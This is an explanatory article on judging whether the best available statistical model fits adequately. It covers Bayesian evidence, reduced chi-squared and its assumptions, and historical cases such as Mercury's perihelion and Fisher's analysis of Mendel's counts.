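# Judging whether the best available statistical model is good enough when no alternative is specified

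## Why can the best model in a set still be a bad one?

In model comparison, an analyst specifies two or more models and ranks them by how well they account for the same data. One model always ranks first, even when every model fits badly. Scientists who have found the best available model may therefore still want to know whether it describes the data adequately. Answering that question is a separate task, called model checking, and it is hardest when nobody has a better model to offer.

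This problem arises in every school of statistics but is most awkward in the Bayesian one, where degrees of belief are expressed as probabilities and revised as data come in. In *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, the physicists Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008) called it unsatisfactory that Bayesian model comparison returns a preferred model even when all the candidates fit poorly. With a fourth colleague, they repeated the criticism in *Should we doubt the cosmological constant?* (March, Starkman and colleagues, 2010), a study of the standard model of cosmology, writing that the method can identify the best known model but not whether its absolute quality is high or low.

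### Twenty tosses and the basic terms

A small set of data is enough to show the difficulty. Here is a record of twenty tosses of a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

The record comes from a standard textbook, *Bayesian Data Analysis* by Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, which presents it as a sequence of yes/no outcomes. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, trace their example of dependent trials to section 6.3 of the book's 2013 edition. The record has seven heads and thirteen tails, with only three switches, or tosses that differ from the one before.

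A model is a probability distribution for the data, together with its free parameters (the unknown numbers the analyst has to estimate) and, in Bayesian work, a prior distribution for those parameters. The textbook's model for this record has one parameter, θ, the chance of heads. In this model, the tosses are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The prior describes what the analyst believes about θ before seeing any data. Here it is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

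The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model, viewed as a function of the parameter while the data stay fixed. Each head contributes a factor θ and each tail a factor 1 − θ, so the likelihood of this record is θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³. It is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ at the best-fitting value, θ = 0.35. It falls to about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ at θ = 0.5 and 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ at θ = 0.9.

The posterior distribution is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled to total one. It describes what the analyst should believe about θ after seeing the data. For the twenty tosses, the posterior mean is 8/22, or about 0.36.

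Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives a single number for the whole model, its evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood:

∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³ dθ = 7! × 13! / 21! ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁷

Suppose that someone proposes a second model, in which the tosses are again independent but the coin is exactly fair. This model has no free parameter, so its evidence is (1/2)²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio of two models' evidences for the same data is the Bayes factor, which here is about 1.55 in favour of the fair coin. The fair coin comes out ahead even though θ = 0.35 fits the record better than θ = 0.5, because the model with unknown bias also spreads its prior over values such as 0.9, which lower its average likelihood. On the scale that Starkman and colleagues use, a Bayes factor below about 3, like this one, is inconclusive, and one of about 150 is strong evidence.

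### The closed list

To turn evidences into probabilities for the models themselves, the analyst gives each model a prior probability and applies Bayes' theorem. For model j on a list of N models, with data d:

p(Mⱼ | d) = p(d | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ) / [p(d | M₁) p(M₁) + … + p(d | M_N) p(M_N)]

The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the sum of the numerators for all the models on the list, so the posterior probabilities must add up to one, however badly the models fit the data.

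If two models have equal prior probabilities and evidences of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴³, the better one has a posterior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ / (10⁻⁴⁰ + 10⁻⁴³) = 1/1.001, or 99.9%, and the other has 0.1%. Evidences of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ would give the same percentages, because only the ratio of the evidences matters. If a set contains only one model, that model gets 100%, and no observation that is possible under it can lower the figure.

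Suppose we add a third model with an evidence of 10⁻³⁰ for the same data that gave the first two models 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴³. With equal priors, the former favourite's posterior probability drops from 99.9% to about one in ten billion. Nothing in the original calculation indicated that this could happen. Starkman and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator in Bayes' theorem, which yields a correct posterior probability only if the sum covers a reasonably complete set of models. An analyst who treats the list as complete assigns zero prior probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed models is true, and no data can raise that probability under Bayes' theorem.

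For the twenty tosses, equal priors give the fair coin a probability of 61% and the coin of unknown bias 39%. Both figures depend only on the number of heads. All 77,520 arrangements of seven heads and thirteen tails give the same two evidences, and therefore the same probabilities. Because both models treat the tosses as independent, the long runs in the record don't affect the comparison, even though they are the first thing a person notices.

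A p-value can show how unusual the runs are. It is the probability, if the model is true, of a test quantity at least as extreme as the one observed. If the test quantity is the number of heads, the fair coin passes easily, because it produces seven heads or fewer in 13% of sets of twenty tosses. It does much worse if the test quantity is the number of switches. Twenty tosses contain nineteen neighbouring pairs, each with an even chance of being a switch if the coin is fair, so the expected number is 9.5. The probability of three or fewer is 1,160/524,288, or 0.0022, so the model that won the comparison would produce so few switches about once in 450 repetitions of the experiment.

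The same problem arises within a single model. A posterior distribution over θ also totals one, and it ranks values of θ only against each other. The psychologist Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, describes it as showing which parameter values are "less bad" than the rest, without showing whether the least bad are any good. Princeton University's lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* add that the posterior does not reveal whether the data are unlikely to have come from the model as a whole. In this example, the posterior mean would still be 0.36 if the coin had alternated between heads and tails for most of the record.

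### Why an evidence needs a benchmark

We can't tell that a model is bad from the absolute size of its evidence, because evidence shrinks as data accumulate, even for a model that is exactly right. If a fair coin is correctly modelled as fair, the model's evidence halves with every toss. It is about 10⁻⁴ after 13 tosses and about 10⁻⁴⁰ after 133, mainly because a long sequence of tosses can come out in a great many ways.

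When the data are continuous measurements, a model's evidence also depends on their units. The model gives the data a probability density, which is a probability per unit of whatever is being measured, so the likelihood of n measurements has units of [data]⁻ⁿ, as Starkman and colleagues note. Converting ten lengths from metres to millimetres divides the density by 1,000 for each measurement, and so divides the evidence by 10³⁰, although the fit has not changed. The units cancel in a Bayes factor, provided both models refer to the same data in the same units, which is one reason statisticians have usually been content to work with ratios.

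To judge one model on its own, then, an analyst has to know what value a good model would be expected to reach with this much data, in these units. The benchmark might come from simulated data, as it did in effect for the switches, where the number three was compared with the distribution expected under the fair-coin model. For measurements with known errors, the usual starting point is the residual, the difference between an observation and the model's prediction, usually divided by the measurement error. If a model predicts a length of 10.0 cm and a ruler good to 0.1 cm gives 10.3 cm, the residual is 3. Dividing by the error removes the units and makes it possible to say how unusual a residual is. With normally distributed errors, a true model produces a residual of 3 or more, in either direction, about three times in a thousand. The sum of the squared residuals is chi-squared, the most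 common measure of overall fit in the physical sciences.

### Mercury: a misfit with no rival

For more than half a century, astronomers could not explain one large residual in Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, advances by about 574 arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree each) per century. The pull of the other planets, calculated from Newton's law of gravitation, accounts for about 531 of these, leaving about 43.

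The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier discovered the excess by reanalysing observations made between 1697 and 1848. In 1859 he put it at 38 arcseconds per century, which Simon Newcomb corrected to 43 in 1882, according to the historical summary in *Solution to an ultra-centennial problem*. The astronomy article *small changes* gives a modern value of 42.45 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 0.65, so the Newtonian prediction misses by about 65 times the measurement error. Le Verrier's measurement error was larger, but neither he nor other astronomers of the time doubted that the discrepancy was real, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*.

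Astronomers had no better law of gravitation to compare with Newton's. In a paper that MacTutor's *12th September* dates to that day in 1859, Le Verrier proposed adding to the existing model an unseen planet, later known as Vulcan, or a belt of small bodies close to the Sun. This was a sensible guess, because he had earlier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict the position of Neptune, which observers found in 1846. But astronomers searched for Vulcan at one total eclipse after another and did not find it. Einstein published the explanation on 18 November 1915, according to MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*, deriving it from his nearly finished theory of general relativity. The theory predicts an extra advance of 42.98 arcseconds, which differs from the observed value by less than the measurement error.

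A comparison of only the gravitational laws available in 1890 would have given Newton's a posterior probability of practically one. But Newton's law left part of Mercury's motion unexplained, and the comparison could not use that discrepancy, which mattered in the search for a successor. As early as 1907, Einstein wrote that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. Starkman and colleagues cite the case as one in which a poor fit drove the need for new physics before any explicit alternative existed.

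A large residual showed that something in the combination of Newton's law, the known planets and the observations was wrong, but not which part. In 1859 the misfits for Uranus and Mercury looked much alike, although the first was explained by a missing planet and the second required a new theory of gravity. Astronomers kept using Newton's law in the meantime, and many Bayesians would say they were right to, because there is little point in rejecting a model with nothing better to replace it.

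### Truth, rivals and use

Part of the disagreement arises because "is this model any good?" can mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same model.

Someone may want to know whether the model is true, meaning that the process behind the data has the form the model describes. The low p-value for switches is relevant here, since three switches would be rare if the coin were fair and the tosses independent. In many fields, though, the answer is known beforehand. Kruschke, like Gelman and other advocates of model checking, assumes that a descriptive model of real data is almost surely wrong. Testing whether the model is literally true then amounts to testing whether the analyst has collected enough data to expose the error.

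A model can be false even when no available rival does better. Newton's law was false in 1890 but had no serious competitor. A false model can also do better than the true one on a particular set of data. If the coin in the running example had a true bias of 0.35 and independent tosses, the fair-coin model would still have done better on these twenty tosses. A Bayes factor can compare two models when both are on the list, but it can't account for a rival that nobody has written down, such as a model in which each toss tends to repeat the last. Starkman and colleagues consider this unknown rival the central problem. They take the question of whether a model describes the observations well enough to mean how strongly one should believe that no other reasonable model would describe them better. They call the posterior probability that an unlisted, better model exists "doubt".

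Whether a model is good enough for a given use depends on the user as much as on the data. Newton's law predicts that Mercury will reach perihelion about half a second too early on each 88-day orbit, an error that matters a great deal for a theory of gravity but not for pointing a telescope. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to the practice of Bayesian modelling, gives no general rule for when to change a model that fails a check. Analysts may tolerate the failure or repair the model, depending on their goals and on what the repair would require. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) goes further and treats a check as an assessment of usefulness instead of correctness. It studies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule that the relative odds of picking one option over another should not depend on what else is available. The psychologist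 Amos Tversky had demonstrated violations of the rule by 1977, so merely showing again that it is false would have added little.

Whether the coin model is good enough also depends on its use. The independent-toss model may be adequate for a rough estimate of the overall share of heads, although it will probably overstate how precise an estimate from twenty clustered tosses can be. Someone betting on the next toss should be more wary of it. Given these data, the model with unknown bias puts the chance of another tail at 14/22, or 64%, but eleven of the twelve earlier tails were followed by another tail.

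## Why should chi-squared come out near one per degree of freedom?

For chi-squared, an analyst can work out beforehand what value a true model would be likely to give. Take N measurements yₙ, each with a known error σₙ, and a model that predicts the value f(xₙ) at the point xₙ. Then

χ² = Σ [(yₙ − f(xₙ)) / σₙ]²

Physicists and astronomers usually choose the parameter values that minimise this sum. *Error estimation in astronomy* (Andrae, 2010) shows that these values also maximise the likelihood if the errors are normally distributed, because the logarithm of the likelihood is then −χ²/2 plus a constant.

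*Numerical Recipes in C* (1992), a textbook of scientific computing, gives the usual rule of thumb for the minimized chi-squared, which is that a "‘typical’ value of χ² for a ‘moderately’ good fit is χ² ≈ ν". Here ν is the number of degrees of freedom, normally the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters. The reduced chi-squared, which is chi-squared divided by ν, should therefore be close to one for such a fit.

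### Chi-squared at the true parameter values

Suppose that the model is true and that the analyst already knows the true parameter values, so there is nothing to fit. Each residual rₙ is then simply the error in one measurement divided by σₙ, the standard deviation of that error. If the instrument has no bias, rₙ has an average of zero and a variance of one. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so

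E[rₙ²] = 1 + 0² = 1

where E means the average over many repetitions of the experiment. The sum of N such terms averages N. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

The spread around N does depend on the shape of the error distribution. For normal errors the average of rₙ⁴ is 3, so the variance of rₙ² is 3 − 1² = 2. The variances of independent terms add, so chi-squared has a variance of 2N and a standard deviation of √(2N). With 50 measurements, chi-squared should be about 50 ± 10. If the errors followed the Laplace distribution, which produces more outliers, the average would still be 50 but the standard deviation would be nearly 16.

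### What fitting takes away

In practice the analyst doesn't know the true parameter values and picks the ones that minimise chi-squared. The minimum can't be higher than chi-squared at the true values, and it is usually lower. In a linear model, fitting each independent parameter lowers it by one on average.

Three readings of a length show why fitting a parameter lowers chi-squared. A ruler whose readings have a standard deviation σ of 0.1 cm gives 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cm for an object that is really 10.0 cm long. In units of σ, the residuals from the true length are 0, 1 and 2, so chi-squared is 5. Fitting the length by minimizing chi-squared gives the mean, 10.1 cm, which changes the residuals to −1, 0 and 1 and reduces chi-squared to 2. The drop of 3 equals 3 × (10.1 − 10.0)² / 0.1². For N readings with mean m and true length μ, the drop is N(m − μ)²/σ². Since the mean of N readings has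 a variance of σ²/N, the drop averages exactly one.

The same argument works for any linear model, meaning one that adds up fixed functions of x, each multiplied by a parameter. A straight line a + bx is linear, and so is a polynomial, because the parameters enter only as multipliers. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, treat the general case with matrices. Their argument is easiest to follow after dividing every measurement and prediction by its error, so that all the errors have size one. Let y be the list of N measurements and X the design matrix, a table with one row per measurement and one column per parameter, containing the value of each function at each point. Minimising chi-squared gives the predictions

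ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call H the hat matrix, because it turns y into ŷ ("y-hat"). Applying H a second time changes nothing, since the best fit to a set of points already on the model's curve is that same curve. For the same reason H leaves the true curve unchanged if the model is true. The residuals after fitting are therefore (I − H)r, where r is the list of errors and I the identity matrix. Because H is also symmetric, the sum of their squares is

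χ²ₘᵢₙ = rᵀ(I − H)r

The errors are independent with variance one, so the products of different errors average zero and only the diagonal entries of the matrix count:

E[χ²ₘᵢₙ] = Σ (1 − Hₙₙ) = N − tr(H)

The trace of H, tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal entries. A trace stays the same if the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so tr(H) = tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX]. This is the trace of a P × P identity matrix, which is P, so the expected chi-squared is N − P.

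For a straight line through five evenly spaced points with equal errors, the diagonal entries of H are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 2. The squared residuals average 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 3. The end points have the most influence on the slope, so on average the line passes closer to them than to the points in the middle.

If the errors are normal, the minimum also follows a chi-squared distribution with N − P degrees of freedom. Fitting removes the noise in P of the N directions, and the noise in the other N − P is still independent and normal. The variance of the minimum is therefore 2(N − P).

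Subtracting the number of parameters from the number of data points, N, gives the degrees of freedom only if the parameters are independent. Andrae and colleagues give the example of a model f = θ₁ + θ₂, which has two parameters but can only fit a single constant. Its design matrix has two identical columns, so the trace of the hat matrix is 1 and there are N − 1 degrees of freedom.

Extra information about the parameters has the opposite effect. Suppose another experiment has fixed the slope of a line at 3. Gould shows in *χ2 and Linear Fits*, a set of lecture notes for astronomy students, that imposing a linear constraint like this raises the expected chi-squared by exactly one if the constraint is correct, and by more if it is incorrect.

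### Fifty, give or take ten

Gould's worked case has 58 data points and 8 parameters, which leaves 50 degrees of freedom. The expected chi-squared is therefore 50, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 50) = 10. Gould accepts values of 41 or 57 but not 25 or 108.

High values can come from a model that is wrong. If no choice of parameters reproduces the true curve, the expected value gains another term:

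E[χ²ₘᵢₙ] = N − P + Σ bₙ²/σₙ²

where bₙ is the average gap between the data and the fitted model at point n. The extra term is a sum of squares, so an inadequate model can only raise the expected value. If the gap were as large as the measurement error at all 58 points, chi-squared would average 50 + 58 = 108.

But chi-squared would also average 108 under a true model if the real errors were 1.47 times the stated ones, since 1.47² is about 2.16. Chi-squared alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The manual for the plotting program gnuplot recommends plotting the residuals, which may reveal a systematic trend. Residuals that curve from positive to negative and back would suggest that the function is wrong. If they scatter evenly but too widely for the stated errors, understated errors become more plausible.

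The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, cautions that a poor fit can still produce narrow error bars on the fitted parameters. The usual error bars come from the stated measurement errors, whether or not the curve passes near the data. If the stated errors are too small, chi-squared will be too high and the parameters will look more precise than they are.

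### From chi-squared to a p-value

With K degrees of freedom, the p-value of a fit is the area under the upper tail of the chi-squared distribution:

p = ∫ f(t; K) dt, from t = χ²ₘᵢₙ to infinity, where f(t; K) = t^(K/2 − 1) e^(−t/2) / [2^(K/2) Γ(K/2)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With two degrees of freedom, the integral simplifies to e^(−χ²/2), so the three ruler readings, with a chi-squared of 2, have a p-value of 0.37. In Gould's case, the p-value is 0.23 for a chi-squared of 57 and about four in a million for 108.

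The reduced chi-squared has a standard deviation of √(2/K), so it stays closer to one as the data accumulate. The same reduced value can therefore be ordinary in a small data set and almost impossible in a large one. Here are the figures for 1.2:

| Degrees of freedom | Chi-squared | Standard deviation of reduced chi-squared | p-value of 1.2 | Reduced chi-squared that has a p-value of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
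| 10 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.285 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 120 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.045 | 0.000012 | 1.07 |

A true model gives a chi-squared per degree of freedom of 1.2 or more in over a quarter of experiments with 10 degrees of freedom, but in only about one in 80,000 with 1,000. No single cut-off can therefore work for both. Rejecting every fit above 1.5 would discard 13% of true models at 10 degrees of freedom, yet at 1,000 it would accept a chi-squared ten standard deviations above the value expected from a true model. This is why the Particle Data Group tells physicists to report the number of degrees of freedom along with the ratio.

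A tiny p-value doesn't mean that the misfit is large. At 1,000 degrees of freedom, understating every error by about 9% would raise a true model's chi-squared to 1.2 per degree of freedom, and very large data sets can reveal even smaller faults.

*Numerical Recipes in C* suggests rough thresholds for p-values. Above 0.1, the fit is believable. Between 0.001 and 0.1, it may be acceptable if the errors are not normal or are somewhat larger than stated. Below 0.001, the model or the fitting procedure is in doubt. The book tolerates p-values as low as 0.001 because real measurements contain more outliers than the normal distribution predicts, and because truly wrong models often have far smaller p-values, such as 10⁻¹⁸. It adds that anyone who regularly accepts fits with p-values near 0.001 should find out why, since true models with correct errors would produce p-values that low only about once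 in a thousand fits.

### What the rule assumes

The derivation of N − P and the p-values rests on these assumptions:

- The model is true for some values of its parameters.
- The measurement errors average zero, so no systematic error shifts the data.
- The analyst knows the size of each error independently of the fit. Someone who sets the errors so that the reduced chi-squared equals one has nothing left to test.
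- The errors are independent. If they are correlated in a known way, a more general formula for chi-squared takes the correlations into account.
- The values of x are exact, or nearly so.
- The model is linear, and its P functions are linearly independent at the points measured.
- The analyst minimises chi-squared freely. A prior, or a limit such as "the slope must not be negative", changes the count.
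- The analyst chose the form of the model before seeing the data.
- The errors are normal.

The errors must be normal for the usual variance and p-values of chi-squared to hold, but not for its average. Andrae and colleagues advise against using chi-squared when the errors are not normal, because minimising it no longer maximises the likelihood. Gould considers the minimisation well defined even then, and useful when an astronomer knows little about the errors beyond their variances. Gould's position is sound if the aim is only to check whether chi-squared is near N − P, but without normal errors the analyst has no standard formula for how near it should be.

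### Pearson's test and Fisher's correction

The English statistician Karl Pearson introduced the chi-squared test in 1900, for counts in categories. Counts come without separate error bars, so the test takes the expected scatter from the model itself:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For twenty tosses of a fair coin, the expected counts are ten heads and ten tails. The record has seven heads and thirteen tails, so chi-squared is 9/10 + 9/10 = 1.8. There is one degree of freedom, because the number of heads fixes the number of tails. The p-value is about 0.18, and like the Bayes factor, it doesn't depend on the long runs. If the analyst instead fits the chance of heads, the expected counts become seven and thirteen, the same as the observed counts. Chi-squared is then zero with zero degrees of freedom, so these totals can't test the model.

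Pearson did not subtract degrees of freedom for parameters estimated from the data, an error Ronald Fisher corrected in 1922. The difference matters most in small tables, such as one that sorts people by vaccination and illness. Pearson counted three degrees of freedom for the four cells. Fisher subtracted two more because the overall vaccination and illness rates were also estimated from the data, which left one. A chi-squared of 5 has a p-value of 0.17 with three degrees of freedom and 0.025 with one, so the correction could reverse a conclusion. In a later textbook, available online at Classics in the History of Psychology, Fisher told readers to count the "degrees of freedom in which the observed series may differ from the hypothetical".

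### Fits that are too good

Chi-squared can also be suspiciously low. In Gould's example, a true model would give a value of 25 or less about once in 840 experiments. Gould attributes such a low value to overestimated errors, which here would be about 1.4 times too large. *Numerical Recipes in C* agrees that the cause is almost always an overcautious experimenter, and very rarely fraud. Errors shared between measurements can also lower chi-squared. If a badly calibrated ruler makes every reading 0.1 cm too long, the fitted length shifts by the same amount, so the readings differ from it by less than their stated errors would suggest.

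A reduced chi-squared below one is weak evidence of overfitting in a linear model chosen in advance, although many astronomers read it that way, according to Andrae and colleagues. An overfitted model has enough freedom to follow the noise, but each unnecessary parameter lowers both the expected chi-squared and the degrees of freedom by one, so their ratio stays at one. A model with 48 parameters and 58 data points would probably predict new data badly, yet its expected chi-squared is 10 with 10 degrees of freedom. Overfitting pushes the ratio below one when the analyst undercounts the model's freedom, for example by trying twenty functions and counting only the parameters of the one that fitted best.

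The best-known case of suspected data doctoring concerns Gregor Mendel, the monk whose experiments with peas between 1856 and 1863 founded genetics. Mendel's theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one in the second generation after a cross. He counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled seeds among 7,324, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831. Chi-squared is 0.26 with one degree of freedom. The fit is good but ordinary, since a true theory would fit at least this well in about 39% of experiments.

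The results are much stranger taken together. Chi-squared values from independent experiments can be added, along with their degrees of freedom, and Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, did this for all of Mendel's published counts. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reproduce the figures:

| Mendel's experiments | Degrees of freedom (expected chi-squared) | Chi-squared |
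|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 |
| Ratios in egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 |
| Individual plants given as illustrations | 20 | 12.49 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 |

The total is about half its expected value. Fisher calculated a p-value of 0.99993, which means that if the ratios were true and the counts were random and honestly reported, a fit this close would occur only 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000. Piegorsch, in *The Questions Of Fit In The Gregor Mendel Controversy*, gives about 3 in 100,000. The suspicion depends heavily on the total. Fisher noted that the result for three traits alone might occur once in twenty genuine trials.

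Overestimated measurement errors are not an obvious explanation here, because the expected scatter follows from the ratios and the number of plants. Fisher's second argument concerned the 2:1 ratios. Among plants showing a dominant trait, two-thirds should be hybrids. To identify them, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and classed it as a hybrid if any of the ten lacked the trait. But a hybrid has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of producing ten offspring that all show the trait. Among 600 plants, Mendel expected 400 hybrids, and this procedure should have identified only about 377.5 of them. The published number was 399.

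Fisher concluded that most of the data had been "falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", and suggested that an assistant might have been responsible. Pires and Branco propose a less damning explanation. In their model, Mendel repeated an experiment when the result looked poor and reported the better of the two attempts. If he did this whenever the p-value was below about 0.2, the p-value for the total falls from 0.99998 to 0.66, which is unremarkable. Mendel did mention repeating one experiment that gave 60:40 where the theory predicted about 67:33, but he reported both results. The selection model is plausible, but the counts for egg and pollen cells still have an unusually high p-value of 0.98.

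## When does the chi-squared rule mislead?

Scientists often apply the chi-squared rule where some of its assumptions fail. The model may be nonlinear, for example, or they may have adjusted the error bars after seeing the fit. Chi-squared per degree of freedom can then be close to one for a bad model or far from one for a true model.

### Curves with hidden freedom

The derivation of N − P degrees of freedom applies to linear models. To show how badly this count can fail for other models, Andrae and colleagues use a curve with three parameters, the amplitude A, the frequency B and the phase C:

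f(x) = A cos(Bx + C)

They argue that this curve can pass through every point in any data set where no two measurements share the same x, because a high enough frequency lets it swing up and down between neighbouring points. Chi-squared would then be zero for every such data set. The model would therefore have zero degrees of freedom, whereas subtracting its three parameters from the N data points gives N − 3.

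Their condition is too weak. If the positions are evenly spaced, a distance d apart, every cosine obeys

f(xₙ₊₁) + f(xₙ₋₁) = 2 cos(Bd) f(xₙ)

so each value restricts its neighbours, whatever the frequency. Take measurements of 1, 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The outer two add up to 2, but the right-hand side is zero, so no cosine fits. The best this model can do is a flat line at 2/3. If the third measurement comes from x = 3 instead, a cosine with A = 1.155, B = 2π/3 and C = −π/6 passes through all three points exactly.

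For the claim to hold with any number of points, the distances from the first point to the others must not add up to zero when multiplied by any integers that are not all zero. Kronecker's theorem then guarantees that some frequency B brings the angles B(xₙ − x₁) as close as desired to any chosen combination. With A larger than every measurement, the curve can come arbitrarily close to all the data, and chi-squared can come arbitrarily close to zero.

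Physical limits on the frequency usually rule out such wild curves, but even a realistic search over frequencies can lower chi-squared by more than the parameter count suggests. Astronomers run such searches when they look for planets in measurements of a star's velocity. *The Lick-Carnegie Exoplanet Survey* (Vogt, Butler and colleagues, 2010) estimates that its 241 velocities of the star Gliese 581 contain about 2,525 independent frequencies. On pure noise, fitting a cosine at one fixed frequency lowers chi-squared by 2 on average, one for the amplitude and one for the phase. Choosing the best of 2,525 frequencies lowers it by about 2 × (ln 2,525 + 0.58), or 17, but subtracting the three fitted parameters accounts for a drop of only 3.

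The effective number of parameters in a nonlinear model can also change during a fit. Andrae and colleagues add a second cosine to the first, with its own amplitude, frequency and phase. If the second cosine's amplitude falls to zero, its frequency and phase no longer affect the predictions, so the model has two fewer effective parameters.

Priors cause similar trouble. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line whose slope cannot be negative. If the true slope is far above zero, the limit has no effect, and the expected chi-squared is N − 2. If the true slope is exactly zero, half of all data sets would favour a falling line. The limit forces these fits to be flat, which raises the expected chi-squared to N − 1.5. The right benchmark therefore depends on the slope the analyst is trying to estimate. Normally distributed priors are easier to handle. Bruno and Sommer (2022), in *On fits to correlated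 and auto-correlated data*, treat each one as an extra measurement of its parameter, so it adds one term to chi-squared and raises the expected value by one.

For a nonlinear model, N − P is a good approximation when the data determine the parameters so tightly that the model is almost linear over the range of values that remain plausible. Bruno and Sommer find that, for measurements that are averages of many samples, the error in this approximation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. An analyst who doubts that a model is close enough to linear can simulate data from the fitted model, refit each simulated set and average the resulting chi-squared values. Andrae and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reduced chi-squared for nonlinear models, and that approximating the model by a linear one near the best fit doesn't help, but their examples don't support a ban this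 broad.

### A small signal in a large total

Even with the right number of degrees of freedom, the noise in reduced chi-squared can hide a real fault in the model. With 1,000 data points, reduced chi-squared has a standard deviation of 0.045. If the model leaves out a real effect that adds 25 to chi-squared, reduced chi-squared rises by only 0.025, and a total chi-squared of 1,025 has a p-value of 0.28.

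The same effect is easy to detect if the analyst knows what shape to look for. Adding it to the model as one linear parameter would lower chi-squared by about 25, and a useless parameter would lower it that much in fewer than one in a million data sets. Two models fitted to the same data share most of the same noise, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one chi-squared from the other. Andrae and colleagues write that with 1,000 points nobody can reliably tell models apart if their reduced chi-squared lies between 0.865 and 1.135, but this applies to comparing each model with the benchmark of one, not to comparing the models with each other.

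Subtraction requires a second model. Press (2005), in *"What Is Better Than Chi-Square?" and Related Koans*, looked for a test that could find a local misfit without one. He considered counts in a very large number of bins, such as how often each short DNA sequence occurs in two collections of genes. If the collections differ in only a few bins, the ordinary scatter in all the others makes the difference harder to detect.

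Press's remedy is to find the p-value of the most discrepant bin and multiply it by the number of bins. On this "best-bin" test, a single residual of 5 standard deviations among 1,000 bins has a p-value of 0.0006, although the total chi-squared could easily be an unremarkable 1,025. The test beats chi-squared when the fault affects fewer bins than roughly the square root of the total, or about 32 of 1,000. Press also tried a Bayesian method and a more elaborate test based on the sorted p-values of all the bins. Neither did much better than running the best-bin and chi-squared tests and doubling the smaller p-value.

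The best-bin test misses the misfit if the same 25 units of chi-squared are spread over ten neighbouring points. Each residual is then only about 1.6 standard deviations, and among 1,000 points more than a hundred would be that large by chance. The sign of misfit is that all ten neighbouring residuals fall on the same side of the model.

### Misfits in the order of the data

Chi-squared can't detect a pattern in the order of the residuals, because shuffling them doesn't change their sum of squares. Twenty coin tosses with seven heads pass Pearson's test against a fair coin, with a p-value of 0.18, even if all seven heads come first.

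Testing the tosses one at a time is even less informative. For a fair coin, each toss has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every residual is either 1 or −1. Chi-squared is then exactly 20 with 20 degrees of freedom. Under the rule, this record counts as a perfect fit, and so would twenty heads in a row. Press found a general form of this problem when comparing two samples of equal size. A bin that holds t counts in total contributes a variance of 2 − 2/t to chi-squared, instead of the usual 2, so a bin with a single count contributes none. Press recommends converting each bin's exact probability into the equivalent normal residual before squaring it.

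That fixes the p-value, but the test still ignores order. To take order into account, the analyst has to test a quantity that depends on it, such as the number of switches. The record has 3 switches and 16 repeats, compared with an expected 9.5 of each. Pearson's formula gives a chi-squared of 8.9 with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.003, close to the exact two-sided value of 0.004.

This version still assumes a fair coin. Shuffling the record avoids that assumption, because every arrangement of the same heads and tails is equally likely if the tosses are independent, whatever the coin's bias. Of the 77,520 possible arrangements, only 164 (0.2%) have three switches or fewer. For measurements made over time, an analyst can shuffle the residuals in the same way and compare the correlation between neighbours before and after shuffling, although fitting a curve also introduces slight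 correlations.

Astronomers sometimes replace chi-squared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Andrae and colleagues recommend, but it also ignores the order of the residuals. It compares the residuals as a group with the normal distribution by finding the largest gap between the share of residuals below some value and the share that the normal curve predicts. Its advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to count degrees of freedom.

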